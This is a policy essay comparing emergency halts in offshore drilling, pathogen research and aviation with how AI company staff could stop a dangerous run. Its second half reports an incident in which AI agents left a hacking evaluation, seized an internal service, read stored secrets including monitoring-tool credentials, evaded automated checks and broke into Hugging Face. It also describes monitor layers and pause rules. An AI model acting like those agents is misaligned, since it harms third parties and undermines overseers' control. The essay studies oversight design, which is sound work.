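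Salazar relied on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main federal statute on offshore drilling. It allows the department to suspend work that threatens "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. The department's regulations also allow a suspension when operators need to install safety equipment.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for deepwater rigs, sued on June 7, and other service companies and shipyards joined the suit. On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the government from enforcing the moratorium while the case continued. Courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning roughly that the agency has not connected its decision to the facts it found. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services,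 L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), Feldman concluded that the companies could probably show this.

He objected mainly to the department's safety report, which dealt with BP and the Deepwater Horizon and did not analyze the danger from the other 33 rigs. The report described the extra risks of drilling beyond 1,000 feet, but the order halted drilling beyond 500. Feldman also found no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower option, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety requirements. The government had also damaged its credibility by implying, in the report's summary, that seven outside engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Five of them, along with three other experts, said publicly that they disagreed with the blanket six-month halt, which the department had added after their final review.

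Feldman wrote that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the harm to the companies, and he did not require a government to prove every rig dangerous before halting them all. He called the spill an unprecedented disaster and described the deaths and the damage, so the Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) was unfair to accuse him of ignoring the emergency altogether. But when he weighed the public interest, he listed jobs, the local economy and the energy supply and did not discuss what a second blowout would do.

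### A second order and slow permits

The injunction changed little in the Gulf. On July 8, an appeals court refused the government's request to suspend it because there was no sign that anyone was about to start drilling. Companies presumably did not want to begin a well costing $1 million a day if another order might stop them within weeks.

That order came on July 12. In the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), Salazar defined the halt by equipment instead of depth. It covered drilling with a blowout preventer on the seabed, or with one at the surface on a floating facility, until November 30. He gave three reasons and considered each sufficient on its own. Investigators needed time to find out what had gone wrong, the industry had no effective way to contain a deepwater blowout, and the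 Macondo spill was using so much cleanup equipment that there might not be enough for another spill.

The second halt covered much the same rigs as the first, and Feldman later held the department in contempt for imposing it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. An appeals court reversed that finding in 2012.

Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. Rigs stayed idle for months longer because the Department of the Interior required each operator to meet certain conditions before the regulator would approve a well, including showing that it could contain a blowout on the seabed. In February 2011, in a case brought by the drilling contractor Ensco, Feldman ordered the department to decide on several delayed applications within 30 days. On February 28, about nine months after the six-month halt began, the regulator approved the first new deepwater well of the kind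 the moratorium had stopped.

### How the premises held up

Other rigs could have shared some of the causes of the Macondo blowout, although much of what went wrong looked peculiar to that well, including the leftover spacer and the pressure test that the crew explained away. Transocean and Halliburton worked for other operators too, and a few manufacturers made most of the industry's blowout preventers. When BP drilled relief wells to stop the leak, tests found unexpected faults in the preventers on those wells too. The government also gave Feldman the results of tests on shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. In one study, the rams on three of the six rigs failed to cut the pipe at the pressure used. A later study, using various types of ram, recorded failures on 7.5% of 214 pipe samples. Feldman found it "incomprehensible" that these studies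 could show a problem at 500 feet. His objection about the depth was reasonable, but the failures were direct evidence that blowout preventers on other rigs might not work.

In January 2011, the National Commission on the spill concluded that the failures cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry. Salazar could not have known that the previous May, but his second and third reasons would have applied even if BP alone had made the mistakes, because no company could have contained a deepwater blowout and all of them relied on cleanup crews who were busy.

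Most of the permitted rigs had passed a government inspection since the explosion, which Feldman counted in their favor, though he accepted that passing might mean little if the rules were inadequate. In June 2010 the failed blowout preventer was still on the seabed, so nobody could be sure what inspectors should look for. By October the department had a list of requirements and could judge operators one at a time, as CDC's working group did with the agency's laboratories in 2014. The case for stopping everyone is therefore strongest in the first weeks and weakens once there is a test that a safe operator can pass.

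Salazar wrote that the catastrophic consequences of a blowout mattered "regardless of the probability of such an event". Taken literally, this would justify a permanent ban. BOEMRE (2010), the offshore regulator, later estimated that a catastrophic spill would happen about once every 26 years and cause $16.3 billion in damage. On those figures, the chance of such a spill in any six months is about 1.9%, and the expected loss is about $315 million.

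If the halt destroyed $1 billion of value, it would have to reduce the chance of a spill by 6.1 percentage points ($1 billion ÷ $16.3 billion) to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the chance was only 1.9% to begin with. Even if a second spill would have done $40 billion of damage because nobody was free to fight it, the halt would need to reduce the chance by 2.5 points, which is still more than 1.9. So the severity of a spill could not justify the moratorium unless the accident had also revealed that drilling was more dangerous than its record suggested. Salazar argued that it had, because deepwater drilling had begun in earnest only in the late 1990s and its good record was therefore weak evidence of safety.

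The Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) objected that a halt would not address the root causes of the accident. The moratorium did end before any of the main investigations had finished, but the time was well spent. During the halt, BP sealed the well, cleanup crews became available, and companies began building equipment to contain a blowout. They had a strong motive, since they could not drill without it.

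BOEMRE also issued new drilling rules in October. They required a negative pressure test, the kind that the Macondo crew misread, and made operators get the regulator's approval before replacing the heavy mud in a well, the step that proved deadly at Macondo. This adds a check from outside the company, although the official approves a written procedure and does not judge the test result. BOEMRE could have written these rules without halting drilling, but the moratorium ensured that few deepwater wells went ahead without them.

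### Forecast and actual losses

Forecasts of the damage to jobs differed widely, and later evidence was milder than all of them.

| Source | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, early forecast | 23,000 lost temporarily | |
| Joseph Mason, Louisiana State University, September 2010 | 19,536 lost | $5 billion less economic activity in the region |
| Federal interagency report, September 2010 | 8,000 to 12,000 lost temporarily | 31,000 fewer barrels of oil a day in late 2010 and 82,000 fewer in 2011 |
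| Joseph Aldy, 2014 | Net gain in Louisiana's oil-dependent parishes | |
| Government production figures | | Gulf output down by about 230,000 barrels a day from 2010 to 2011, from all causes |

In *New Study*, a post for the American Petroleum Institute, Van Ryan (2010) presented Mason's figure as 40% to 60% higher than the government's, when it was 63% to 144% higher.

When officials called the companies in the summer, they learned that most had kept their workers, although the early forecasts had assumed that companies would lay off the crews of idle rigs. The officials estimated that the number of rig workers in the Gulf had fallen by about 2,000. In the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on deepwater drilling, employment rose by 0.7% between April and July. Only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefits because of the moratorium, but that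 count excludes self-employed workers, who could not claim.

These figures make the moratorium look less harmful than it was, because BP was spending heavily on the cleanup in the same places. Aldy, an economist who had worked in the Obama White House, measured the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium, so his result does not show that the halt was harmless. Companies also kept their crews because they expected to need them again within months. A two-year or open-ended halt might have led to the layoffs that the early forecasts assumed.

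The output figures are also hard to interpret. Output fell in 2011 by almost three times the forecast effect of the moratorium, but slow permitting and the normal decline of old wells contributed to the fall. Oil left in the ground can still be produced later, but the loss was permanent for any small supplier that went out of business. The interagency report predicted that small firms would suffer most.

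### Pathogen research

Experiments, rather than an accident, led to the first halt in pathogen research. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape or that someone might copy it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, though researchers with US funding had to wait for new federal rules.

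No law enforced the pause. It held because few laboratories could do the work and the leading ones, in several countries, had signed. The signatories also decided for themselves when there had been enough discussion.

The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014, three months after CDC announced its influenza lapse. It paused some gain-of-function research, meaning research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause covered only experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread among them through the air. It did not cover routine testing of natural strains. The government stopped new funding for the experiments and asked researchers who already had federal money to pause voluntarily, but the pause did not affect privately funded work.

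The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS virus does not readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers wanted to adapt it to mice to test drugs and vaccines. The argument about a shared cause was weak here. The CDC staff who mishandled anthrax and contaminated a flu culture were not doing gain-of-function work, and stopping that work elsewhere would not have prevented their mistakes. The lapses did show that careful laboratories make errors, which matters more if the virus can start a pandemic. The case for the pause therefore depended mainly on the third premise.

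NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, when its parent department began reviewing such projects individually before funding them.

A wider halt began on May 5, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Axios reported that Trump had implied such research might have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the pause would last until the government had a safer policy. A 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and universities had prepared for it. Under the order, officials had 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025).

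They took 441 days. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor until August 2025, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on July 20, 2026. It turns the pause into a permanent ban on federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread and making it resistant to treatment. The policy covers any microbe or toxin, not only the three kinds of virus named in the 2014 pause.

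Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can receive funding if an independent panel finds that it falls outside the ban. But the 2025 suspension still applies to such research until the panel is working and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by January 16, 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, lists the agency's earlier suspension orders and describes implementation as under way.

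The new policy also requires a lead researcher who realizes that a project may meet the definition to halt it immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report such work can mean up to five years without federal funds. The penalty makes it riskier to keep quiet about a doubt, though a researcher who stops still loses time on their own project.

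The drilling moratorium had an end date and ended early, whereas the 2025 suspension was to last until officials wrote a policy and put it into effect. Oil companies also had lawyers, senators and thousands of workers pressing to end the moratorium. A few dozen laboratories have much less influence, so their work can remain suspended only because officials are slow.

### Grounding one aircraft model

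Aviation regulators usually ground one model of aircraft and leave the rest flying. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators soon suspected new software that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, told pilots how to respond and let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the model, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

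The halt covered one model, the 737 MAX, rather than one company. This was sensible because the suspected cause was software that older 737s did not have, and anyone could tell from an aircraft's records whether it was a MAX. Every airline that flew the MAX had to ground it, including many that had never had an accident with the model.

The MAX also shows the danger of waiting for certainty. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency expected its instructions to pilots to keep the risk acceptable until Boeing changed the software. If it had treated the first crash as probable evidence of a fault shared across the fleet, it would have grounded fewer than 400 aircraft and prevented the second crash.

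### Comparing the halts

| Halt | Evidence of a shared cause | Who could enforce it | Work moving abroad | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Moderate | Interior Department, through permits | A few rigs left | Oil companies, suppliers and some workers |
| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | No accident | Nobody | Limited by signatories in several countries | The researchers |
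| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Weak | Funding agencies, for federal money only | Possible | Grant holders |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Disputed | Funding agencies, for federal money only | Possible, though not with US money | Grant holders |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Strong after the second crash | Aviation regulators | Almost none | Boeing, airlines and suppliers |

Regulators could enforce a halt most easily when the work was visible, as with a drilling rig or an airliner, and needed their permission. A government that controls only research funding has less power to stop the work. The 2026 policy says that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States will require new legislation, and it can only urge institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

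Feldman worried that rigs would leave the Gulf, and at least one, Diamond Offshore's Ocean Endeavor, went to Egypt in July 2010. But almost all were still there in September, because moving a rig is expensive and the oil was in the Gulf. A rig that moves takes its blowout preventer with it, so if the equipment is faulty, the danger moves to another country's coast. Driving work abroad could be worse in pathogen research, because a foreign laboratory can repeat an experiment from a published method and an escaped virus can cross borders. The 2026 policy bars US money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", but it can't restrict work that other governments fund.

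The cost of a halt often fell on people who had done nothing wrong. After the MAX crashes, Boeing paid airlines billions of dollars in compensation, so the company at fault bore much of the loss. The National Commission's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* records that BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost income. This was less than 6% of the $1.8 billion that officials expected drilling companies to cut from their spending. If a government made the company at fault pay more, that would be fairer to the others, and they might resist a halt less.

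Operators could instead agree among themselves to stop, as the flu researchers did. That takes no new law and can work across borders, but only if nearly everyone who can do the work joins, and each signatory falls behind anyone who does not. The flu researchers faced less of this pressure because they were competing for publications and grants, and most of the leading laboratories had stopped together. Competing companies also have to consider antitrust law, which may limit what AI developers can agree to.

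## Could AI company staff stop a run?

The smallest halt at an AI company stops one computing job, such as a training or evaluation run. An employee can stop a run only if they can see the danger, have the technical means to end the job, have the right to decide, and know what counts as grounds for stopping. A rigger with stop-work authority who is near the crane usually meets the first three conditions. At an AI company any of the four can be missing, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

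### What people at OpenAI decided

The agents that broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13 had left the test environment of a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. The table follows the account OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July response did not know how much this mattered |
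| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 4–6 | Agents had overloaded a shared internal service, and responders found that they had also taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter access |
| July 7 | The fixes were in place | Restarted the hacking evaluations |
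| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity again, and the evidence pointed to Hugging Face | Stopped the active runs, then blocked the evaluation altogether |

The restart on July 7 is harder to defend than the advice of June 27. By the time of the restart, responders knew that agents had taken over one of the company's own systems. They treated the episode as a fault in the service, closed the route the agents had used, and resumed the same kind of test within two days. Nobody had yet worked out what the episode implied about the agents, which were on the internet again by July 8.

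Offshore, work could not have resumed until the person with ultimate work authority determined that the imminent risk had passed. A similar rule might have prompted someone at OpenAI to ask why the agents had attacked the service. But that person would also have needed to hear from the team that had seen the warning signs in May.

### Seeing the danger

OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors, its best tool for spotting misbehavior, on the ExploitGym evaluations. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this software scans that reasoning for signs of trouble. The company had such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work.

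OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors may give less warning of the next incident, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation to catch behavior it already knew had occurred, and agents may misbehave differently next time.

Staff had also seen parts of the problem without connecting them. The July response came about six weeks after the internal team's observation in May, and the leaders in charge still did not understand what the team had seen. News of CDC's influenza lapse took about as long to reach the agency's director. In both organizations, the people who could order a wide halt lacked crucial information, and those who first noticed something knew only part of the problem.

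An AI system can also interfere with the alarm. Axios reported that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alerts. A pressure gauge on a rig can give a misleading reading, but a well cannot seek access to the instruments that monitor it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident independently. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who look at what agents are doing may notice things that software misses, at least with current models.

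### Halting the job

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says that stopping one training run is technically simple and that most of the delay would come from getting permission. Stopping every run that poses the same danger is much harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no "red button" for AI. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them.

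OpenAI's response shows that stopping every run can be difficult. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of experimental models involved. On July 29, they found and shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic. The six-day gap arose because staff did not have a complete list of what was running. It can't be explained by a lack of authority, since the whole company was working on the response by then.

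The company is building a tool that would let responders find and halt evaluations by type of job, agent or test. Without such a tool, a responder who is authorized to stop a dangerous evaluation may still leave copies of it running elsewhere.

Software can also end a task without waiting for a person. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a system that scans a model's actions during a test and blocks apparent attempts to escape. The system ends the task, then alerts a human. No one has to be awake to make the decision, but the system can stop only behavior that it recognizes.

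### The right to decide

On June 27 the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests the final decision may have been someone else's. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, gives all final decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, since the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can handle a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with company leaders.

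Other employees have a right to report concerns about violations of the framework, and the company undertakes to investigate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise treats employee warnings as one way of detecting an incident, along with automated monitoring and outside complaints. Response teams then investigate and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" the incident. That wording does not establish which team members may end a run over a colleague's objection.

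Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the document describes.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company softened that language in February 2026.

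Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously tell a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, that the company was breaking the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Neither power would stop a run, and the decision to pause one presumably rests with the company's leaders.

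Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, according to Google (2026). In April, the laboratory added a governance section to version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and says the framework depends too much on internal judgment. Control over releases is also the wrong way to stop a dangerous test. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a forum that approves releases might never have considered it.

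None of the three companies appears to give every employee the power to halt a run. Their frameworks mainly deal with slower decisions, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release or to develop further. Leaders can reasonably spend weeks on those decisions, reading reports and consulting advisers, but a responder who gets an alert at night needs a rule they can apply without a meeting.

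### Knowing what counts as grounds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how companies' safety frameworks set conditions for stopping development if safeguards can't manage a model's risks. The usual trigger is a capability. OpenAI, for example, committed in its framework to pause development once a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune (2026).

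A capability threshold would not have helped the responders decide what to do on June 27, because it is based on what a model can do and they had to judge what one was doing. Staff had asked the agents to hack, so signs of hacking did not by themselves show that something was wrong. The responders needed to know where the agents were hacking, because attacks on anything other than the assigned target were a reason to stop the test, whatever the agents' purpose.

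OpenAI is now writing triggers of this kind. Its planned framework would set a required response for each level of severity and cover behavior such as trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and evading another company's security. In September OpenAI said it had introduced clearer rules for when to escalate a concern. Escalating means telling someone more senior, so the first responder may still not know whether to end the run before that person replies.

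The company also acknowledges that agents' misbehavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. CDC staff similarly lost time in 2014 debating whether the contaminated flu sample met the definition of a reportable event. A short list of observable triggers would help, provided staff could also stop a run for reasons not on the list.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced its new rule for the most serious alerts on August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It works in four steps:

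1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
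4. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Paged responders may also end the experiment outright. The company was still building a system to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answered, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

The monitoring is compulsory when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. For Astra, a more powerful model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a substantial overhead.

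Several layers of monitoring are necessary because serious violations are probably rare. Suppose a system checks a million agent runs a week and ten contain a serious breach. If the first detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, it will raise about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them real. Checking each for half an hour would take about 500 hours. If a second layer dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 18 alerts a week, of which eight are real. That is few enough to investigate, but the second layer has also dismissed about one real breach.

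The rule reverses the burden of proof, since doubt leads to a pause. It also resembles Toyota's andon cord, except that software triggers it, not a worker, and a 30-minute limit replaces the point where the assembly line stops.

Whether half an hour is short enough depends on how fast the agents work. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, so the pause could come an hour after the finding. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web. A pause an hour into the intrusion would have prevented much of the harm, though possibly not the first theft of data.

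The phrase "false positive" could weaken the rule. The responders of June 27 found that their alert reflected real activity, traced it to a hacking test and concluded that the test could continue. A responder today might call such an alert false because the agents were supposed to be hacking, much as the crew at Macondo attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to the bladder effect. OpenAI could prevent this by specifying that an alert is false only if the agents stayed inside the boundary.

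The rule also pages three teams without publicly naming one person who must act, so each team could wait for the others. Automatic termination would solve that problem, because the run would stop if no one responded.

### The offshore rule beside OpenAI's

| | US offshore stop-work authority | OpenAI's rule for critical alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the work | Everyone on the facility, including contractors | Responders whom the system has paged |
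| Trigger | A person's judgment that there is an imminent risk | An alert from the monitoring system |
| If people are unsure | Work continues unless someone calls a stop | Responders should pause after 30 minutes |
| If nobody responds | Work continues | Work continues until automatic termination is ready |
| Who approves a restart | The holder of ultimate work authority, in writing | OpenAI has promised to clarify this |
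| Reprisal | Procedures must let people stop "without fear of reprisal" | The published rule makes no such promise |
| Legal force | Federal regulation | Company policy |

Offshore stop-work authority is weakest when a worker has only a private suspicion to act on. OpenAI's rule should make stopping easier because a responder can point to an official alert, and pausing is the normal response once a deadline passes.

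But the rule does not let an employee stop a run after noticing something the monitors have missed. The internal team that saw agents using the internet in May had not been paged. Under the new arrangements, such a team could escalate its concern, but someone else would decide whether to stop the run, whereas any worker offshore can call a stop.

The lack of a promise against reprisal matters more for a responder who goes beyond the rule than for one who follows it. A company would find it awkward to punish someone for pausing after 30 minutes, as instructed, but an engineer who ended an expensive training run on a hunch would be much more exposed to punishment.

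### Proposals for pauses called by technical staff

The most detailed proposal for letting AI staff stop a training run comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. In her design, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a run at once if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger.

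The employee would give the instruction to stop to a single point of contact, who would carry it out. Senior staff would take turns in this role and, while in it, would stay away from the model in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. Within an hour, the employee might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would have the final say on whether to resume.

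A spy or a disgruntled employee could use the power for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse's answer is to require senior approval for any pause of more than an hour. This limits the damage well, because someone who stopped a run for an hour every day would waste about 4% of its time and colleagues would soon become suspicious. She also offers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to answer quickly. Which version is better depends on how fast a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, since a request would be too slow if that might take only minutes.

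Hastings-Woodhouse cites stop-work authority and the andon cord as precedents, but gets some details wrong. She writes that stop-work authority is not part of US federal law, although federal regulations have required it offshore since 2013. She also describes the cord as stopping production automatically, when pulling it first summons help. This supports a milder proposal, in which any employee could summon help with almost no effort or disruption, and the run would pause only if the helper could not resolve the doubt by a deadline. An AI company could adopt this by letting staff trigger the same page as its monitors.

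Her proposal also includes hold points, at which the technical team would have to convince the board that continuing was safe. These would come before training began, between its main stages, before anyone used the model internally and before it received new permissions. She also recommends emergency drills, modeled on US government exercises in sending urgent intelligence to top officials in under ten minutes. OpenAI has instead given safety drills a lower priority in its current framework, in favor of continuous testing of its safeguards, which can show that a monitor works but not that a responder knows how to stop a run.

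*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at different companies pledge to pause their work if certain conditions are met. This is closer to a strike than to stop-work authority. It could slow a whole field, but it would do little to stop a single evaluation that went wrong overnight.

### Where the comparison with a rig breaks down

Most of the people in danger on a rig can call a stop, but the people at Hugging Face could not. A company could partly make up for this by letting outsiders contact its responders directly. OpenAI accepts outside reports of incidents, but Hugging Face could hardly have used that channel before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI.

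Copying the offshore definition of imminent risk would not work either, because the break-in at Hugging Face caused no physical or environmental harm. AI companies need grounds for stopping a run that include damage to other people's computers and data. They also need to act on early signs, because the harm may happen on a system they can't see.

Most of the workforce also can't see the danger. A roustabout can see a frayed sling while walking past, but few employees at an AI company have reason to read the logs of someone else's evaluation. Giving every employee the power to stop a run would add little unless more of them could see what was happening in it. Wider access carries its own risk, so a company that tests dangerous models has good reason to limit it. The power would be most useful to the people who already work with a run, such as researchers, security staff and the engineers who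 maintain the computers.

In other respects, a computing job is easier to stop than a well. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a paused run can usually continue from the latest copy, and a false stop wastes some hours of computer time. This makes automatic shutdown more practical than it is for most offshore work. A rig's blowout preventer closes the well by itself only in an extreme emergency, but an AI company can let software end a test whenever an agent crosses a boundary. People would still need the power to stop a run over dangers nobody had thought to program into the monitors, such as the behavior OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

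## What the law protects when AI employees object

An engineer who stops a run over something the monitors missed may have no company rule to support her, so she would have to rely on the law if her employer punished her. Section 11(c), the main US protection for workers who raise safety concerns, deals with workplace hazards, but an AI run that goes wrong usually endangers people and computers elsewhere. California now has a law written for AI staff, and Congress is considering another. Both would protect an engineer for reporting the danger but not for ending the run.

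### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* bars them from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem.

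SB 53's definition of "covered employee" probably leaves out most of an AI company's staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An on-call responder presumably qualifies, but an engineer who keeps the computers running may not, and the Institute considers the definition ambiguous. Other employees have protection only if they report a breach of SB 53 itself, and not if they report a danger that breaks no rule.

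Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the legislature also narrowed the bill before passing it. One change removed contractors from the bill's coverage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On the Deepwater Horizon, a similar rule covering only BP's own employees would have left out 119 of the 126 people on board.

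A covered employee who reports a danger must have reasonable cause to believe it comes from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

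The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack, but nobody has suggested that it caused harm on that scale. The OpenAI staff who saw an agent break the rules by using the internet in May could have met the definition only if they reasonably believed the behavior might lead to something far worse.

SB 53 also gives no figure for how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a "material" risk. Suppose that pausing a run costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the danger is real. The pause is worthwhile for society as a whole if the chance of a real danger is above 1 in 1,000. A judge might well decide that 1 in 1,000 is too low to be material, which could leave an employee unprotected even when they were right to raise the alarm.

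Under California's *SB 53*, an employee who meets these conditions has a fairly strong claim. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for an order against the developer, and if she wins, the court can make it pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds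 that employers must give staff written notice of their rights every year.

This schedule suits a slow problem, such as an understaffed safety team, but is much too slow for a run that is already going wrong. The Hugging Face break-in came about six weeks after OpenAI staff first noticed the agents' behavior, so the directors might not have received a quarterly summary until after the break-in.

SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to accept a warning, either. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites New York Times reporting on two OpenAI employees. Months before the break-in, the employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The tests continued,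 even though the employees had identified the right problem.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover more people than SB 53. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They would need to reasonably believe that they were reporting an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a weakness that could let someone steal or hack the technology.

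According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, a violation can also be a company's failure to deal with a serious danger from its AI to public health and safety or national security, even if that failure is not illegal. This standard is easier to meet than California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and it fits the warning about monitoring well.

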